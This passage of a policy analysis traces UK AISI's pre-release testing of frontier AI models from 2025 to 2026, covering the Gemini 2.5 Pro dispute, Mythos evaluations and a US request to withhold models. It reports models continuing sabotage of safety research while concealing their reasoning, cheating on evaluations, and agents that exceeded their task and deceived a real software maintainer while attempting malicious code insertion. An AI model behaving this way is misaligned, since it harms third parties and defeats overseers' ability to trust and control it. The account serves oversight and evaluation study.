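### The letter and Google DeepMind's reply

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, protested over the case outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June (PauseAI, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, 2025). Its British branch then had volunteers email their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

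PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) was published on 29 August with 60 signatories, and three more have since signed. The signatories include the former defence secretary Lord Browne, the Bishop of Oxford, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google and other developers pledged in them to assess models before deployment, with outside evaluators "as appropriate", and to explain any part governments played.

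The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Their complaint was mainly about secrecy. Google had released the model without a safety report, had then published a "minimal" card with no real detail about outside tests, and had not confirmed to journalists whether bodies such as AISI took part. They asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once it is publicly accessible;
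- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the exact dates of their work.

The letter was a little unfair about the documents because it did not mention the June technical report, which contained several pages on what outside groups had tried and found. But its complaint about governments was still correct, since that report did not mention AISI either.

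The signatories did not cite the Bletchley testing statement, even though it is the text that deals most directly with government testing. The Seoul pledges probably suited their purpose better because they set out what each company would do. When the UK government announced those pledges at Seoul, it described them as building on "groundbreaking agreements" with the companies at Bletchley Park.

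Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, its spokesperson said that "as part of our development process" the company's models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that this included Gemini 2.5. Most readers would take this to mean that AISI had tested the model before its public release.

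Google DeepMind gave a fuller answer to TIME, which had seen the letter before publication. It confirmed that it had shared the model with AISI and named three of its other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said that AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March. The spokesperson's statement could still be accurate if Google considers an experimental model to be in development, but it omitted the most important fact, that AISI did not have the model before release. This was also more serious than anything in the letter, whose signatories had complained that they could not find out whether AISI was involved.

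Google does not seem to have explained the delay. AISI may have lacked the staff to start in March, the two sides may not have agreed terms, or Google may have been in a hurry. In 2024 Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only one of four developers to give AISI a model before release, and as a London company it could not easily use Meta's argument that it dealt mainly with the American institute. Its record suggests that under a voluntary arrangement AISI has to secure access again for each new model. The lapse may have been temporary, because an MP assumed in a question in January 2026 that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 with AISI before release.

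Critics could have chosen companies other than Google. TIME noted that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had focused on Google because it was close by.

### Whether testing afterwards is enough

The 2023 testing statement calls for outside tests "before and after" deployment. If the March release counts as deployment, giving the model to AISI afterwards meets only the "after" part.

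Google could offer two defences. The first counts its own tests together with AISI's. In one passage of the statement, participants acknowledge that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", without specifying who should assess them. A developer that tests its own model before launch and gives it to a government afterwards has arguably satisfied that passage. But a later passage, on the role of governments, applies "before and after" specifically to external evaluations. The UK government also recorded that participants, in welcoming the new institutes, highlighted the benefits of international collaboration on outside evaluation of models "before they are deployed", with no mention of evaluation afterwards.

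The other defence is that outside tests do not have to be government tests. This is correct. Apollo Research or another private group could have tested the model before 25 March, but Google has not claimed that any did.

Even if both defences fail, Google did not necessarily break a promise it made at Bletchley, because the statement makes governments responsible for ensuring that outside tests happen. If Gemini counts as a British model, the British government also fell short of the principle. Fortune treated the United States as Google's home, and if Gemini counts as American, there is no public sign that the American institute tested it before launch either.

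AISI's later work could still help Google fix faults, especially since the company kept releasing new versions until June, but could no longer affect the first public release.

### What counts as deployment

All of this assumes that the March release counts as deployment, a term the statement does not define. Google has not publicly explained how it reads the term, but Doshi's account suggests that an experimental release could be considered a stage of development. On that reading, deployment came only with the production launch in June, and AISI may well have had the model before then.

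| If deployment means | Date in 2025 | Did AISI have the model first? |
|---|---|---|
| Public access of any kind | 25 March | No, by Google's own account |
| Access for all users of the Gemini app | 29 March | Only if Google shared it within four days |
| General availability of the finished model | June | Possibly; Google gave no date |

Releasing a model in stages is sensible because developers discover some faults only when people use it, and a company that starts with a small group can correct those faults before they affect many others. Nobody would normally call it deployment when a company lets a few hundred invited people try a model.

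Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than keeping it to a small group. PauseAI UK argued that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, it has been "deployed in every meaningful sense". The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback on what happens when the brakes fail. His comparison exaggerates the danger, since Google's tests did not find that the model had reached a dangerous level, but he was right that calling a product experimental makes no difference to someone it harms.

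The statement's wording also supports the critics' reading. It refers to governments' duty to protect their citizens in countries "where frontier AI models are deployed", and those citizens are exposed to a model's risks as soon as they and the people around them can use it. Google's reading would also let a developer choose when the duty to test begins. The developer could call a model experimental for months while millions of people used it, and still claim that any test in that period took place before deployment.

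Google showed soon afterwards that it could collect feedback without a public release. It announced Deep Think, a more powerful mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said it would take extra time for safety evaluations and give the mode to "trusted testers" before releasing it widely, SecurityBrief reported. AISI could have tested the March model during a similar period.

PauseAI UK's definition also has a practical difficulty. Google made at least three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly accessible between March and June. If each one counts as a separate deployment, AISI would have had to test three times in about three months, when its standard tests alone took one to two weeks. For the May version, Google itself reran only some of the hacking tests and a child-safety check, and otherwise relied largely on the March results. A workable rule would probably require a full outside test before the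 first public version and shorter tests for updates, unless an update made the model much more capable.

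## Claude Mythos Preview and what early access allowed in 2026

The best evidence for the voluntary arrangement comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. AISI had already been testing the model, and published findings on its hacking abilities six days after the announcement. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing.

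Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company held the model back mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software faults. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for defence. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that there were roughly 50, including Microsoft and Apple. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old.

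Some people thought the company was exaggerating. The machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Others recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2, primitive by later standards, too powerful for general release.

Doubters could not settle the argument by trying Claude Mythos Preview themselves, as they normally can with a new product. AISI could not have bought access a week after the launch, as it could with a public chatbot. Anyone outside Anthropic's circle of partners had to rely on the company's word or on a tester the company had given access.

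### When AISI received the model

Neither side seems to have published the date of early access, but their documents narrow it down. Anthropic made the first early version available to its own staff on 24 February. It also gave outside groups, including government organisations, pre-release "snapshots", which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The system card does not name several of these testers.

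One of them was almost certainly AISI. The card includes results from an unnamed tester who checked whether the model would sabotage research on AI safety. In one test, the later of two snapshots carried on with sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models. On 27 April, AISI published the same three figures in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* and wrote that it had tested pre-release snapshots.

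AISI therefore had at least two versions of the model before 7 April, early enough for Anthropic to include the test results in a document it published that day. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates AISI's access to the April launch, which is hard to reconcile with those results. Assuming AISI did not get the model before Anthropic's own staff did, it had the model for at most six weeks before 7 April.

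That would be generous compared with the few days it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but the true figure could be much lower. One outside tester, which studied the model's ability to do AI research, had so little time that the model could try only a limited number of experiments. Anthropic did not name that tester either.

Anthropic did not open Mythos Preview to the public, so the argument over what counts as deployment, which was important for Gemini 2.5 Pro, does not arise.

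### Puzzles and simulated companies

AISI used two kinds of hacking test. The simpler kind is a self-contained puzzle, which AISI had also used in the joint tests of 2024. "Apprentice" was then the harder of the two levels for which it published scores, and it has since added "practitioner" and "expert" levels. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert puzzles 73% of the time.

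An attack on a real company can require dozens of steps across many machines, and one failure can end it. Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 with the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much text it could process. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so AISI expected it to score higher with a higher limit. It failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems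 that came first, so the result does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

On 13 May, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's summary that the new version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, since a model that succeeds half the time would score three or lower in about one in six sets of ten. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

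The improvement also shows why testing once before launch is not enough. Anthropic had given the newer version to its partners too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and the product's name had not changed. Anyone relying on the April evaluation would have believed that the model could not complete the industrial simulation.

### What the tests could not show

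AISI emphasized the limits of its results. It had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The simulated companies had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked much of the defensive software that real companies use. The model was also not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

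This was a fair reading of the evidence, but it left open the most important question for banks and power companies. AISI said it would build harder ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. By December the earlier reassurance had weakened. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built. Even the hardest simulation is still easier to study than a real company, but the April caveat no longer reliably describes what the best models cannot do.

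Anthropic's most striking claims were about unknown faults in real, widely used software, but AISI tested the model on systems it had built or chosen for the purpose. AISI's results made Anthropic's account of a very capable hacking model more believable, but they did not confirm the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic had claimed.

### What a public tester added

Anthropic's system card is long and often candid. For example, Anthropic discloses that in a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed, and that the test left out some of the browser's defences. But some of Anthropic's measurements had stopped being useful. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that the company gave it from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and Anthropic wrote that the set was no longer informative enough about the best models.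 A perfect score doesn't show how far a model is ahead of its rivals, but AISI's range could still measure differences between the models.

AISI could also compare the result with those of earlier models. It has tracked hacking abilities since 2023, across models from competing companies, and said that two years earlier the best ones could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Its tests have changed since it began. AISI moved from questions in a chat window to puzzles and then to simulated networks, as each kind of test became too easy, and it gave newer models fewer attempts at some puzzles. Stephenson Harwood was therefore wrong to tell its clients that AISI had run the same tests throughout, allowing a like-for-like comparison. But AISI did go back and run some older models, including GPT-4o, on "The Last Ones", which makes the comparison much better than one assembled from different companies'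 announcements.

That record let AISI estimate how fast models' hacking ability was growing, measured by the length of the tasks they could complete by themselves. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, and that it warned against treating any one benchmark as a precise measure. METR had found a similar rate for software engineering, doubling about every 4.2 months.

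These comparisons made Mythos Preview look less exceptional than the April headlines suggested. Within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges. In July, AISI reported that the best models with published weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous model from the public gives defenders several months to repair their systems. Ministers would find that estimate useful, and a developer would struggle to produce it because it requires testing competitors' models in the same way.

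Private testers can do some of this as well, so they were another possible check on Anthropic. The Decoder reported that the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, called it a major advance, and found that a cheaper agent using GPT-5.5 could often do equally well given more time. METR and the research group Epoch AI tested the model before release. AISI, however, had both a long record and no product to sell.

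AISI's most uncomfortable finding for Anthropic came from its sabotage tests, in which the model worked as a research assistant inside an imaginary AI company. The model never started sabotaging the research on its own. AISI then gave it half-finished work in which an assistant had already begun the sabotage, to see whether the model would correct it. The earlier snapshot continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. In 65% of the cases where the model continued, what it told its users did not match its private reasoning, compared with 5–8% for the two older models.

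Anthropic published these figures at launch and said it was "disappointed" by the weakness, which it considered fairly narrow. The reassuring half of the result also calls for caution, because the models could usually tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, and may have behaved better as a result. Still, AISI had found a fault that a customer would have been unlikely to notice, and by testing two snapshots it could show Anthropic that the fault was shrinking before the launch.

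### Who used the findings

Financial authorities reacted before AISI had much chance to influence them. Stephenson Harwood says that officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and other British bodies began urgent discussions within days of Anthropic's announcement, and that American officials reportedly summoned the heads of major banks. Anthropic had also briefed both governments around the launch, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

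AISI's evaluation was more useful for judging how worried to be, and The Star reported that security experts cited it widely. Stephenson Harwood used it to argue for a position between hype and dismissal, and advised clients to focus on installing updates, controlling access to their systems and monitoring them. AISI had given much the same advice and pointed organisations to the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, used the caveat about defended systems to question Anthropic's alarm. Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, drew a less comforting conclusion, saying that businesses "should be worried" about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

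In April, Mythos failed the only industrial simulation in AISI's evaluation, and AISI declined to say whether the model could attack secure systems. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, wrongly said AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure".

It is harder to show that the tests changed what Anthropic did. The company wrote that it had considered outside results in its overall risk assessment, but said its own testing led it to restrict the model. Other launches provide better evidence that testing led to fixes. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. If that is right, it answers one of the questions MPs asked the government in May 2024, which was whether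 any developer had changed a model because of AISI's tests.

In its September 2025 account, Anthropic credited government testers with improvements to its security and described their access. The testers had received systems at several stages of development, in versions the public could not use, along with internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This was far more access than AISI had in its first year, when it settled for a chat window. The Star reported that AISI's researchers still did not receive information about how the leading companies trained their models.

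### The July 2026 incident

Deeper access also made accidents more dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. They found that some of the AI agents in the test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside their remit. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

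On these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These are not reliable rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* noted that the institute still considered this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically told to.

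AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out what a capable attacker could get from the models. Evaluators commonly did both. Tighter limits would have made the test safer but less informative, which is why AISI had been asking for versions with fewer safeguards since 2024.

AISI was partly at fault. It had no system for watching the test as it ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less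 serious than deceiving a stranger, but the finding should have made AISI less willing to trust an agent to stay within its task.

A developer could reasonably take the incident as a reason to hesitate before giving AISI a powerful model with its filters off. But OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own, so it is not an argument for leaving the testing to the companies. AISI was also open about the incident. It named both models, which it had avoided doing in its first published test results in 2024, and planned an independent review by METR. According to Out-Law News, AISI called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action".

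AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations while it tightened security. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week. It had limited the agents' internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed its test design, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

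The pause lasted about two months, a long time when developers were releasing new models every few weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause, on 1 September, without British testing beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But AISI continued some work. The British government told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, apparently during the pause. On 28 September AISI published a new evaluation, run entirely in simulations, of whether models would attempt the kind of attack that its staff had discovered in July. GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models.

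## The American request to keep new models from British testers in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that its testing center, CAISI, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, so the US government could expect early access to new models from five leading developers. In September, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

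### The American agreements of May

The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan. Neither the old nor the new terms seem to be public, so it is hard to tell what changed.

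Officials from across the US government can join the tests through a task force at CAISI and work in classified settings, Cybersecurity Dive reported. AISI, by contrast, had to keep state secrets out of its questions in its first year. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. By May the center had run more than 40 evaluations, "some on unreleased models", according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Like AISI's total, this figure doesn't show how many of the evaluations were on unreleased models.

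The American arrangement was also voluntary. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, expected it to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers would decide whether to fix any faults. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to publish what it was testing for, "not just who it's testing with". NIST's press release about the agreements later disappeared from its website.

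All this was a sharp change for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews of AI as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive traced the change to April, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. By May, officials were also considering mandatory reviews.

Microsoft made an agreement with AISI at the same time as its American one. The two will research how to evaluate high-risk abilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* opens with the claim that Microsoft, Google and xAI would all hand models to both the British and American institutes before release, but the only British agreement it describes is Microsoft's. AISI's description of that agreement mentions joint research but no duty to supply a model.

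Even so, Microsoft treated CAISI and AISI as equals. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said testing for national security risks required expertise that only bodies like the two institutes had.

### Export controls in June

In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share new models with the government 30 days before wider release. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 working days the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations, and much longer than AISI has usually had. The order also ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

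The same month, the government showed that it did not have to rely on voluntary cooperation when it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls in effect barred foreigners from using the models. Officials said that someone could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was potentially narrow, but it withdrew both models for all users, including Americans. According to ITPro, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access.

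About two weeks after the export order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that OpenAI agreed, and cited a source who said both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary process in the executive order did not exist yet. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

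Officials met technology leaders on 4 August to finalise the review process. It would apply only to "closed" models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The White House had still not published the process by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

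After June, a developer had more to fear from refusing an American request than a British one. The US government had just shown that it could take a company's best products off the market. Britain could only ask for a model, and a developer that refused risked bad publicity at worst.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to its system card. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of them, so Anthropic gives it only to vetted users, who at launch were all American organisations.

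The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. People familiar with the matter told the paper that this had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. ITPro said it was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. That is probably wrong, since AISI seems to have had no chance to test Claude 3 in 2024, but by 2026 AISI was regularly testing the company's models.

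Anthropic has not explained the decision. The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain it, because Mythos 5 had been under a similar restriction and, as eWeek pointed out, AISI was still allowed to test it.

The accident at AISI in July, which mostly involved Mythos 5, may have played a part. Anthropic paused some of its outside hacking evaluations in August, and AISI had paused its own riskiest ones. Anthropic could reasonably have waited before giving AISI an even better hacking model with the filters off. But the accident would not explain withholding the model from safer tests, such as the fully simulated ones AISI was running on an OpenAI model at about the same time.

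That model was GPT-6 Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, in a report published on 9 September, that AISI had tested it "only last week", before its public release. AISI confirmed the test later that month in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Its staff had turned off OpenAI's filters against hacking and used other AI models to simulate everything the agent dealt with, so nothing it did could reach the real internet. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks outside its task in that share of the simulations. It invented identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

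Within about a week, one American developer gave AISI its most powerful model with the filters off, while another gave it nothing. The loss was greater than it might seem from Mythos 5.1's short list of users, because Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale as Fable 5.1 that day. AISI could buy access to Fable 5.1 like any customer, but it could not test the model without its filters.

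### The report of 24 September

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. It was also one of the two offices that made the GPT-5.6 request in June.

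Some of the facts are on the record:

- Anthropic's launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to add "domestic and international partners".
- Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
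- The Cabinet Office and AISI both said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Reports of the request rest on anonymous sources. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not respond to questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic either declined to comment or did not respond. The evidence is still fairly strong, because officials in both governments gave the same account and the American official defended the request.

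The claim that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 has less support. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on 1 September without a British test, so the request would have had to reach the company before then. It may well have, since nobody has published its date and officials could have made it privately weeks before Politico heard of it.

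It is also unclear whether the request affected the three models launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these models, and its subheading describes Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit in a month. Neither company confirmed this. All three models were already out when Politico published its story. AISI may have missed the chance to test them early or with fewer safeguards, but it could still test them as a customer.

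### "Every new frontier model"

The senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to go first because OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Only about three weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which contradicts the idea that the policy was to keep new models from British testers until launch. OpenAI might have ignored such a policy, but that seems unlikely because it had agreed in June to let the government vet its customers.

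The official may have meant only that American testers went first. If AISI received GPT-6 Astra after they had finished, there would be no contradiction. This reading fits the case of Mythos 5, which AISI tested even though a US government review had limited it to American organisations. Neither government seems to have said whether American agencies tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI did, so outsiders cannot check.

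But AISI's wait for Mythos 5.1 is hard to explain by American agencies testing it first. American organisations had been using the model since 1 September, and AISI apparently still did not have it on 24 September. If the American tests were over by the launch, AISI should have been next. Otherwise, the White House had let private companies use a model that its own agencies were still testing, while an ally's testers had to wait.

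The official also said, according to Politico, that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, which may explain the delay. Testing a model takes days or weeks, but securing a country's computer systems against it could take many months, and it is hard to tell when that work is finished. British testers who have to wait for it may not see the model until long after its launch.

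"Every" is also too strong, because the review process that officials had settled in August left out open-weight models. The policy was probably recent, too. AISI had at least two versions of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it in April, and the administration only began asking developers to hold back new models in June. Most likely, officials had come to prefer that American agencies test first and were applying that preference one model at a time. Because the framework was still unpublished, they could call this a policy and nobody could check it against a text.

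### The two governments' arguments

The 2023 testing statement partly supports the American argument about home companies, since it gives each government a role in the outside testing of frontier models "developed within their countries". Meta had made a similar argument in 2024, before the American institute had any known agreement to test Meta's models. By September 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed dozens of evaluations, so the White House could fairly say that its own testers could do the testing.

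The statement does not give the home government a right to test models first, and it does not tell developers to keep models from anyone else. It encourages governments to work with like-minded partners such as Britain, but only "as appropriate", which each government can judge for itself. The American request went against the spirit of the Bletchley Park meeting, but it would be hard to show that it violated any part of the text.

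The argument about securing American systems is more about hacking than nationality. A model that can find unknown faults in widely used software is dangerous to everyone who runs that software, and each additional group with access could leak something or have an accident. AISI had just had an accident in July, which would have been a better reason for the request than the companies being American, but nobody in the administration seems to have cited it.

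British and American organisations use much of the same software. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found faults in every major operating system and browser, and repairing one protects customers in both countries. AISI's testers could have helped with that. They had reportedly found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI fixed before launch. Keeping them away from a new model slightly reduces the chance of a leak, but it leaves fewer skilled people to look for faults while the developer can still correct them.

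Trump himself had made a broader objection, that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the dispute. "Globalist" is a strange description of AISI, which is part of one national government. If the remark reflected the reasoning behind the request, waiting for the American tests to finish would not have helped Britain much.

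Before the request became public, reporters asked the British government about Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. A flaw in Fable 5.1, for example, would affect British users as much as American ones.

But this argument shows only that Britain has an interest in the tests. The testing statement recognises each government's responsibility to protect its citizens, but it includes only a plan to share results with countries where a model is deployed, not a plan to share the model itself. On the text alone, Britain's best claim in September was to CAISI's findings on Mythos 5.1. Neither government seems to have said publicly whether the Americans shared any of them.

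Those findings would have been useful, but a poor replacement for access. AISI still could not have compared Mythos 5.1 with earlier models on its own tests, or repeated the sabotage tests it had run on Mythos Preview. American testers might not have run those sabotage tests at all.

The developers could also say that they had kept to the principle agreed at the 2023 summit, which Britain organised. The principle calls for outside evaluation but does not name the evaluator, so developers could satisfy it without giving their models to British testers. METR had examined Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and Anthropic reported that the findings agreed with its own assessment of the model's ability to speed up AI research. If CAISI also tested the model, it had undergone both private and government testing in the United States.

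### The reversal in October

On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to a Reuters report reprinted by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

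According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. That is plausible, but it is also the account that suits the British government best. The administration was changing its approach to AI in other ways that week. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had often dismissed calls for binding safety rules.

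Butcher lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the request also covered Google DeepMind, the White House was treating a London laboratory as an American company because its owner is American. The testing statement did not define "developed within", and in that case the definition would have decided whether Britain could test a model built largely in London.

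The reports do not explain the new terms. Developers may share models with AISI before release, but American agencies could still get them first. Everything published about the reversal would be consistent with a company giving CAISI a model for the 30 days in Trump's executive order and giving it to AISI for the last three days.

### What AISI has tested since

AISI has tested at least one model released since the reversal, and almost certainly two.

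| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes, according to AISI and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed; press reports suggest not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly; its system card covers British testing |
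| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes, from 10 to 13 November |

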